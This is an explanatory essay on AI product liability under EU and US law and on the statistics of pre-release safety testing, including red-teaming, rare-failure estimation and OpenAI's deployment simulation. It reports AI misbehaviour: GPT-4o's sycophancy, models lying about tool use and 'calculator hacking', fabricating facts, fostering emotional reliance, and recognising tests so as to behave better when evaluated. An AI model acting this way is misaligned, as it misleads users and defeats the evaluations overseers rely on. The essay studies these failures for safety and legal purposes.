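The model is a component of the symptom checker. If a defect in the model made the symptom checker defective, the patient can claim the full amount from either company, and the companies can then argue about how to share it. They can't use a contract to limit what they owe the patient. But if the model was free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, only the health company would be liable.

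The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the symptom checker or from the health company's instructions. Good upstream testing could help considerably with that proof. If the base model correctly sent people with chest pain to hospital, and the health company then fine-tuned it to sound more reassuring, test results dated before the fine-tuning would suggest that the health company introduced the defect. Bad results would suggest that the defect was already in the model. The developer bears the burden of proving this defence, so without any results it would have to run the old version again, if it still had a copy.

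The usual defence that a defect arose after the product went on sale is also much narrower for software. A manufacturer can't use it if the defect comes from software or updates within its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A clean test result from January therefore offers little protection if the developer updated the model in March and the patient asked for advice in April. An update can change a chatbot's behaviour within days, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update did in April 2025. A bad result in February would be worse for the developer than no result, because the developer could have issued a correction before the patient used the product.

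#### Disclosure and presumptions

A patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the companies to disclose relevant evidence they hold. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can require a company to compile a new document from its existing evidence, but the directive doesn't provide for ordering a new test. The patient's lawyers are therefore likely to obtain any unfavorable test report in the developer's files, but they can't use disclosure to get results for a test that nobody ran.

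The patient normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the court must presume a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent this kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

A further presumption applies in technically complex cases. If the patient faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or its effect, they only have to show that the defect, or the causal link, is likely. They don't have to explain how the AI works to qualify. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions.

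Causation could be the hardest part of this claim to prove, because the heart attack might have done the same damage even if the patient had been in hospital. But once the patient has established a defect, the court must presume causation if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. A test showing that the model often played down chest pain would help establish both the defect and the presumption, since untreated heart attacks are the obvious consequence. A good test result could help the developer rebut the presumption if the test covered the same version of the model and similar symptoms. A developer with no test results would have little evidence for a rebuttal.

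#### The state of scientific knowledge

A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. The European Parliament and Council specify that this means the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company itself knew. Not having tested for a defect is therefore no defence if an available method would have found it. A good result from a crude test wouldn't be enough either. A bad result in the developer's own files would effectively defeat the defence, because it would show that somebody had discovered the defect.

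The relevant period can include the time when the manufacturer still controls the product, so a testing method published a year after release may count for a model that the developer can update. Member states can remove this defence for some kinds of product, and a few may keep older national rules that already exclude it. The patient's right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product goes on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, so a developer may need its test records long after it has retired the model.

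### The AI liability proposal

The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 for claims that depend on a company's fault. It would have helped claimants get evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had led to the AI's output. Unlike the Product Liability Directive, it could have helped victims of discrimination where national law allowed them compensation. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

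The European Parliament's centrist parties split over reviving the withdrawn liability proposal in a debate on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a liability act that also covered the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, said that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. But Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, counts another centre-right member, Axel Voss, among the politicians who see gaps in the law (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

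Van Sparrentak has identified a gap in EU liability law. Jahangir mentions reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside organisations' systems during testing. The Product Liability Directive would be little help to those organisations, because it compensates only natural persons and exempts a manufacturer from liability if it has neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The AI Act lets regulators fine companies but gives victims no right to compensation.

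### American chatbot cases

Claims in the United States mostly rely on state law about defective products and negligence. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of the Character.AI companion app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company argued that software could not be a product under product liability law. A federal court in Florida rejected that argument on 21 May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

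*Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) describes a decision that let liability claims over a chatbot app proceed past an early attempt to dismiss them. The court treated the app as a product only where the alleged defect lay in its design. The case then settled before an appeal court could consider it, according to *The Warning Label*, a newsletter by the commentator scenarica. Other courts are free to disagree with the ruling, and the evidence was never tested at trial.

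*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In the *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, his parents claim both strict product liability and negligence. They allege that OpenAI shortened its safety testing to release GPT-4o early, and that managers overrode recommendations to delay. They also allege that OpenAI's systems tracked the boy's decline but never stopped the conversations. They therefore rely both on testing that OpenAI allegedly skipped and on what it allegedly knew.

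OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. Proving that OpenAI rushed its tests wouldn't establish that ChatGPT caused the death. To win the negligence claim, the parents would probably also have to show that proper testing would have found the problem, that OpenAI would then have changed the product, and that the change would have made a difference.

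In a California product liability claim, one legal test for defective design requires the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury. A developer without realistic measurements of those risks would struggle to prove this.

Courts have so far made mostly procedural decisions in the OpenAI cases. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of them, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The cases listed in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) include *Raine*. Another case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, is about a man who killed his mother and himself. In April a federal judge refused to halt it while a related state case went ahead, and doubted that the state case would settle every issue, according to Daily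 Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). No court appears to have decided whether OpenAI tested any of its models adequately.

Plaintiffs may not need to show that a chatbot is a product. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the court declined to extend product liability to social media, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains, but a California jury still found in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing addictive features. If chatbot cases are also decided on negligence, they will depend more on what the companies knew and what a careful company would have checked.

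The number of cases is growing. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general announced lawsuits against OpenAI, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) also examines five new private complaints. In an earlier suit that closely resembles the symptom-checker example, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a claim that the chatbot designed a schedule for a patient to come off anti-seizure medication. A developer could test for both hazards before release, at least in simulated conversations.

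Testing is much less informative about what one particular user will do. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A pre-deployment test could have estimated how often the model helps someone who seems to be planning violence, but it could not have identified the gunman.

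### Does liability discourage testing?

A common argument is that liability makes products less safe because companies that fear it will test less, since what they learn from testing can make them liable. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) makes a version of this argument about toxic chemicals. Victims need scientific evidence to win their claims, and the manufacturer is usually best placed to produce it, so the manufacturer can benefit from not doing the research.

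Testing creates knowledge, but a company that avoids testing doesn't necessarily stay ignorant. Once a chatbot is in use, its developer receives complaints and may have records of the conversations. The allegation in *Raine* about OpenAI's own systems concerns this kind of knowledge. A developer can much more easily stay ignorant about other companies' products, such as a hiring tool built on its model.

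Whether knowledge creates liability depends on the law. In the classic American case, *Grimshaw v. Ford*, decided on appeal in 1981, a Ford Pinto caught fire after a collision. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and the tests helped the plaintiffs win punitive damages on top of compensation. But under ordinary negligence law, a company can also be liable for dangers it should have known about.

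Under the Product Liability Directive, whether a product is defective doesn't depend on what the company knew, and the company can't rely on the scientific-knowledge defence merely because it was unaware of the defect. But an unfavourable test report makes the patient's case easier to prove, so the argument still applies under no-fault liability, though less strongly.

Voluntary safety work can also create a liability risk. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim of negligent undertaking, which generally means taking on a protective task and doing it carelessly. A cautious lawyer might conclude that it's safer not to promise much testing.

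Even if knowing about a fault increases a company's liability, testing can still be worthwhile because the company can fix the faults it finds. In an invented example, a test costs €100,000, and there is a 10% chance that the product has a serious fault, which the test would certainly find. The fault would lead to €10 million in damages, and fixing it would cost €2 million. If we ignore the option of withdrawing the product and assume the fix prevents the damages, the company's expected cost is €1 million without the test and €300,000 with it.

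| What happens | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|
| No test | €1.0 million |
| Test, and the fix prevents all the harm | €0.3 million |
| Test, the fix prevents half the harm, and knowledge doesn't affect damages | €0.8 million |
| Test, the fix prevents half the harm, and knowledge doubles the remaining damages | €1.3 million |
| No test, and the court doubles the damages for failing to test | €2.0 million |

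If the fix works completely, the extra penalty for knowledge never applies, so the company should test. The penalty matters when the company can only reduce the harm, which is the normal situation for a general-purpose model. Further training might cut the model's rate of bad medical answers from 2% to 1%, and the developer would then release it knowing about the remaining 1%. In this example, doubling the damages for harm the company knew about makes it cheaper not to test. Also doubling them for an untested product makes testing worthwhile again.

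Shavell (1992) similarly concluded in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* that a company has good reason to find out about a risk under strict liability, because it pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the risk. Under negligence, its incentive depends on whether courts also judge its failure to find out.

A presumption against companies that withhold evidence solves only part of this problem. It discourages a developer from hiding a bad report, but the directive's disclosure duty covers only evidence the developer has, so a developer that never ran the test has withheld nothing. Developers may also ask lawyers to supervise sensitive tests in the hope of keeping the results confidential, since the directive requires courts to protect legal privilege.

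A legal duty to test would help claimants when there is no test report because the developer never ran the test. Skipping the test would trigger the directive's presumption of a defect if the duty counted as a mandatory safety requirement and was meant to prevent the type of injury that occurred. The AI Act does require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but those duties concern large-scale "systemic" risks, and a court is unlikely to apply them to one patient's heart attack. Stanciuc notes that the EU has delayed a core part of the act.

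As a remedy, Wagner proposed presuming causation against manufacturers that hadn't done basic safety tests. That could work for the symptom checker, where a court could reasonably expect tests on common emergencies. It is harder to apply to the developer of the underlying model, because someone would first have to decide which of the model's thousands of possible uses the tests should cover.

There seems to be no good direct evidence on whether lawsuits have made AI developers test less. OpenAI still publishes long reports on its safety tests while it fights these cases, so liability hasn't stopped testing altogether, but it could influence which hazards a company investigates. Developers are probably most tempted to avoid testing for hazards that they can only partly fix and that outsiders are unlikely to find.

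## How many clean tests it takes to rule out a rare harm

If a developer tests for a hazard and finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how many tests it ran and how rare the failure is.

If a model fails at a rate *p*, and each test is independent of the others, the chance that *n* tests in a row come out clean is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A model that gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time has a 99% chance of passing one test and a 37% chance of passing 100 in a row. A developer would have to require 299 clean tests in a row to bring the chance of wrongly passing such a model below 5%.

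If all *n* tests are clean, the same formula puts the failure rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how they use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. Zero dangerous answers in 520 tests would put the upper limit at about 0.57%, or one in 174.

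| True failure rate | Clean tests needed to keep the chance of wrongly passing the model below 5% | Failures in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | 100 |

In the bottom row, a million test conversations would miss a one-in-10-million failure about 90% of the time, yet a billion real conversations would produce about 100 cases. A billion is realistic, since people query language models billions of times a day. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, acknowledge this limit in OpenAI's method, which has an unreleased model answer past conversations.

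Suppose people will use a model a billion times. By the rule of three, its developer would need about three billion tests without a failure, three times the number of uses, to be 95% confident that the expected number of failures in use is below one.

Tests can easily record no failures even when the true failure rate is above zero. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models used a tool that failed at random, at rates fixed in advance. At the three lowest rates, none of the 90 batches of up to 50 trials contained a failure. Even at the highest of those three rates, one in 1,000, each batch had a 95% chance of containing no failures.

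The formula also assumes that the tester notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before trusting a count of zero. If the software that grades a model's answers catches only half of the dangerous ones, a 1% failure rate appears to be 0.5%, and the developer needs 598 clean tests instead of 299 to rule it out.

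### What a clean result does to the odds

The table shows how often a bad model would pass a test. The probability that a model is bad after it has passed can't be read from the table alone, because it also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a clean result should change that belief.

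Take a model that might fail on 0.1% of prompts, which the developer considers an elevated risk, or on 0.05%, which it considers acceptable. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. The worse model has a 59% chance of getting through all of them without a failure, and the better model has a 77% chance. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

$$\left(\frac{1-0.001}{1-0.0005}\right)^{520} \approx 0.77$$

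The developer updates the odds of elevated risk by multiplying them by this ratio. A ratio of 1 would be no evidence, and 0.77 is close to 1. If the developer started at 50%, it should now put the chance of elevated risk at 44%.

The same 520 prompts are much more informative about a common failure. If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result lowers the chance of elevated risk from 50% to about 7%. Kaur concludes that critics are wrong to dismiss safety benchmarks altogether, and the arithmetic supports that for failures this common.

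Kaur assumes that testers can run at most 100,000 independent prompts. With that many, a clean result can't halve the odds of elevated risk if the elevated failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur gets this threshold by comparing each elevated rate with a rate half as high, and the threshold would halve if the comparison were with a model that never fails. The limit of 100,000 prompts is also on the low side, given that OpenAI's researchers have worked with samples of about 700,000 conversations. But halving the odds of a one-in-10-million failure rate would still take about 14 million clean tests on Kaur's comparison.

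Halving the odds that a model is unsafe may not be enough. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. Kaur's rule then requires a clean result that cuts the odds by a factor of 100, which takes 915 prompts for a 1% failure rate and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%.

### What else a test must get right

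Kaur sets three conditions for inferring a model's behaviour in use from a test:

- statistical sufficiency: the test is large enough to detect the difference that matters;
- distributional validity: the test prompts represent what the model will receive in use;
- structural generalization: a pass reflects a general tendency to avoid the harm, and not just familiarity with certain wordings.

Adding more prompts of the same kind only increases the sample size. If a symptom checker fails only in Polish conversations, and the developer tests it only in English, a million clean results put no upper limit on the failure rate in use. Wording can have a similar effect, since some models refuse a harmful request in the present tense but comply when the user puts it in the past tense.

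Kaur measured how far two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, differ from 9,089 queries that real people sent to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This difference is a problem for claims about ordinary use, but less so for claims about deliberate attacks, because the benchmarks imitate attackers and most of the real queries didn't come from attackers.

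Test prompts are rarely independent. Writers often produce them in families from a few templates, and a model that handles one prompt in a family well tends to handle the others well too. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of a family and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

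Published results often omit the information needed to make this correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on its Claude 2 model, which listed four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt but reported the number of prompts with a problem, not the number of bad answers. The report therefore doesn't give the rate of bad answers, although answers are what users receive.

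A larger sample won't necessarily give a tighter limit if the developer also wants to catch unfamiliar kinds of failure. After the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed that they would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours. These assumptions raised the limit from about one in 233,000, under the rule of three, to about one in 35,000. At that rate, a billion conversations would include more than 28,000 cases.

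### Why one failure can outweigh thousands of clean runs

If a tester can repeatedly get a model to produce working instructions for a poison, the model has that capability. The main remaining doubt is whether the tester misjudged the answers. If the chance of misjudgment is 1%, Kaur's method multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 100.

No number of clean runs can show that a model is incapable of writing the instructions, because it may write them only in response to a prompt that nobody has tried. Clean runs put an upper bound on how often the model fails on prompts like those in the test, which is a measure of its propensity.

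A single failure is much weaker evidence about the failure *rate*. If one model fails at a rate of 1% and a safer model at 0.5%, one failure in 520 prompts is evidence for the safer model, because those rates predict about five failures and about three. Kaur states that above a rate of about 0.13% a clean run on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure. That is correct, but above about 0.27% both results favour the safer model, so they don't conflict.

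#### Attack success rates

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of their attacks that worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these rates often can't support claims that one system is safer than another. The rate depends on which harmful requests the testers chose, what they counted as success, and how many attempts they allowed. For instance, if an attack works on a model 1% of the time, a team that allows one attempt could report a 1% success rate, while a team that counts any success in 50 attempts could report 39% for the same attack and model.

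Even when a red team breaks most unsafe models, its failure to break a new one may be weak evidence that the model is acceptable. In an example from Kaur, a red-teaming campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, its failure reduces those odds by only a third. A reader needs both rates to interpret a clean result. Measuring the rate for unsafe models requires trying the campaign on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur reports that almost no laboratory publishes such a measurement.

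### Finding rare failures with fewer tests

The campaign in Kaur's example also answers the objection that this arithmetic ignores how skilled testers choose their prompts, which is not at random. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence as one campaign of the better kind that finds no harm. However, an expert who tries 100 prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has completed one trial, not 100. A second trial requires starting again with a different expert, or at least with no memory of the first attempt.

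Searching for failures also does not measure how common they are. An automated search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss others by searching in the wrong place (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). Anthropic has tried to reduce the first problem by searching for categories of natural queries that cause failures, instead of individual contrived prompts.

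#### Skewed samples and reweighting

A developer can test the dangerous cases more heavily and then adjust the estimated failure rate to account for the oversampling. In an invented example, one conversation in 1,000 is about an overdose. The model answers one in 1,000 of those dangerously and never fails on anything else, so its overall failure rate is one in a million. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about ten on overdoses and almost certainly no failures.

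If the developer instead makes half of the 10,000 test conversations about overdoses, it should see about five failures. Overdoses are 500 times as common in this test as in real use, so each failure is counted as 1/500 of a failure. The five failures then add up to 0.01 in 10,000 conversations, an estimated rate in real use of one in a million. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

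But the developer first had to know that overdoses were the problem. Wu and Hilton (2024) found in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that importance sampling beat random sampling at estimating the probability of outputs as rare as one in a billion in very small language models. They also warn that importance sampling will probably fail if the search can't find any input that produces the rare output, because there is then nothing to reweight.

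In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the fact that failures cluster. On one school maths problem, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's GPT-OSS occurred when one fraction in the question was 2/7. They learned where the errors were and sampled more heavily there, which took up to 156 times fewer runs than random sampling. But they left out combinations of model and problem where errors were too rare to estimate reliably, and those cases matter most for a catastrophic harm.

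The answers can be skewed as well as the questions, because a model usually picks its words partly at random and may answer the same request safely once and dangerously on another attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once. When it answered each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

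To estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled answers from this version, and gave less weight to answers the original model was less likely to write. They could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method needs access to the model's internals, which a developer has but an outside tester often doesn't.

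Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid that requirement by working in stages. They keep the prompts that cause the worst behaviour, generate similar ones, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, six stages reach behaviour with a probability of one in a million. They applied the method to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only to measure excessively long answers, and their prompts came from an artificial random process. They say the resulting probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

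These methods are also hard to check at very low rates, because the obvious check requires a huge random sample. Wu and Hilton could do over four billion runs because their models were tiny. For Llama-3.1-8B, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) used 10,000 random samples as its reference, which is too few to confirm a rate much below one in 10,000.

#### Extrapolation

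Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, try to forecast failures that the test was too small to contain. They estimate, for each test query, the probability that the model will give the harmful answer, even if it is tiny. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add queries. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability exceeded by only one query in *n*, they find that for large *n* it approximately follows

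$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where *C* and *k* are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest test queries.

In an invented example, the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The negative natural logarithm of that chance has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 100,000 will have a chance of about 1.7%. A developer that saw no harmful answers in its test would therefore have reason to worry about a larger release.

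When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. The researchers mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. They also assumed that the queries in use would resemble those in the test, which would not hold if an attacker adapted to the model.

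*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* extrapolates across models instead. The method blends a model with a version that has had less safety training, measures the failure rate in blends where failures are common, and extends the trend to the original model. Both kinds of forecast could help a developer decide what to fix before release. But an error of a factor of ten is large for a legal limit, because it could be the difference between 10 injuries and 100.

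### Common and catastrophic harms

A duty concerning a common failure can reasonably rely on tests. If a symptom checker plays down 2% of urgent symptoms, it has less than a 5% chance of completing 149 independent, realistic conversations about urgent symptoms without a failure. A developer can run far more tests than that and estimate the failure rate. A regulator could require it to publish the number of tests, the number of failures and the resulting upper limit on the failure rate, which would be more useful than a statement that the model passed. These tests measure only the rate of bad outputs, one of the five factors that determine how many people come to harm.

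Clean tests can't provide the same support for a duty to prevent a catastrophe. If a single case would be a breach, the acceptable failure rate may be far lower than a developer can measure, and the methods that might let it estimate such low rates depend on finding related failures or assuming that a trend continues. Kaur recommends that the developer say that clean results can't certify the model, and name the other evidence it relies on. That evidence might include studies of the model's internal workings, trials of how much the model helps people carry out a dangerous task, or structured expert judgement. Nobody has yet calculated comparable limits on what these can establish.

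## Forecasting a model's behaviour in real use

A developer's tests can miss even a common failure if none of them measures it. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

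OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had passed most of its checks. Automated tests of maths, coding and chat behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some staff who had spent time talking to the model said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval. No test measured sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing the risk for a while.

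In the A/B test, unlike in benchmarks, real users asked their own questions in the product. The test failed because it measured approval, and people often approve of flattery. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model, which it thinks probably made the problem worse. Training therefore pushed the model towards behaviour that would score well in the test.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. The sycophancy tests should help to catch another sycophantic model, but they won't catch a different problem that nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI accepted that real use would sometimes reveal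 problems before its tests did.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has since developed deployment simulation, which estimates how often an unreleased model will misbehave by having it answer real past conversations. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model, keeping everything that came before each message and deleting everything after it.
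2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading procedure for each kind on the list, and count the bad replies. Their share of all replies is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

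The fifth step directly checks predictive validity, and few safety tests are checked this way. But the same graders produce both the forecast and the result. A grader that misses dangerous answers will miss them in both, so the forecast can look accurate even when it is too low.

Williams and colleagues tried the method on four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tools, and used another AI model to grade the replies. For the three earlier releases, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts in advance, on 6 March 2026, but they improved the simulation after the release and filed new forecasts on 20 April. The team made these main forecasts before looking at the results, which it did the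 next day, but OpenAI didn't have them when it released the model.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was best at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and both methods covered the category, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

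Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts concerned extremism. Every model had passed all the extremism prompts, so the test showed no change between models, while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 out of 10, so the simulation's advantage is much smaller.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4 and the actual rates for GPT-5.2, the model before it, all per 100,000 replies.

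| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts would have been very useful before a release. The simulation predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple, and it did. The last forecast, for calculator hacking, was wrong by a factor of 21, the worst error for GPT-5.4. Calculator hacking means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The simulation predicted that it would almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

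Across three releases and all 20 categories, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are always hundreds of times as common as others, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate well with the results. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that simply assumes GPT-5.4 will behave like GPT-5.2.

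Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would beat this assumption of no change, but overall it didn't. The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 more stable ones. The larger changes matter more for safety, but a developer doesn't know before a release which categories will have them.

The simulation's advantage over the difficult prompts at predicting actual rates is also uncertain. On the forecasts registered before the release, a lead that large would have arisen by chance about 13% of the time. This figure fell to 0.6% with the revised forecasts, then rose to 4.7% after the researchers corrected two mistakes in the comparison data. They published all three figures and don't treat the last one as confirmation.

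The typical error was modest, with half of the forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) falling within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate. But nine of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 missed by more than that, and all nine were too low. If a law had allowed at most 20 replies per 100,000 that encourage emotional reliance, the forecast of 10.6 would have supported releasing the model, but the actual rate of 32.1 would have broken the law.

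Some of these forecasting errors may be fixable. To find their source, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after the release. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. They found that with a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the real product's, and say they have since fixed this. Only forecasts for later models can show whether the fix worked.

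Better software won't stop the rates from changing, however. One model's rate of misbehaviour varied from week to week, typically by more than the difference between one model and the next. Changes to the standing instructions may explain part of this. Whatever the cause, a legal limit on a rate would need to specify the period over which a regulator measures it.

It is hard to say whether deployment simulation would have caught the GPT-4o problem. Sycophancy isn't one of the 20 categories, although emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusions are similar. If those categories had missed it, the audit for new misbehaviours would have had to detect it. The main evidence that the audit works is one case identified in hindsight. The audit would have found calculator hacking, a fairly common misbehaviour, before the release of GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared.

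### Models that recognise a test

Replaying real conversations also helps reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, as Volkswagen's cars did in the laboratory.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and asked it to classify each as a test or as real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs from traditional tests as tests, depending on the kind of test, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The traditional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mislabelled mostly came from people trying out the model or doing their homework. According to OpenAI, the model labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, so it could hardly distinguish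 them from real ones.

A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about being tested while it answers. The researchers therefore also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying. In tests designed to reveal deception or cheating, GPT-5.2 stated that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how somebody might grade or monitor it in more than 60% of those test runs and in 0.12% of real conversations. The simulated rates were all within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

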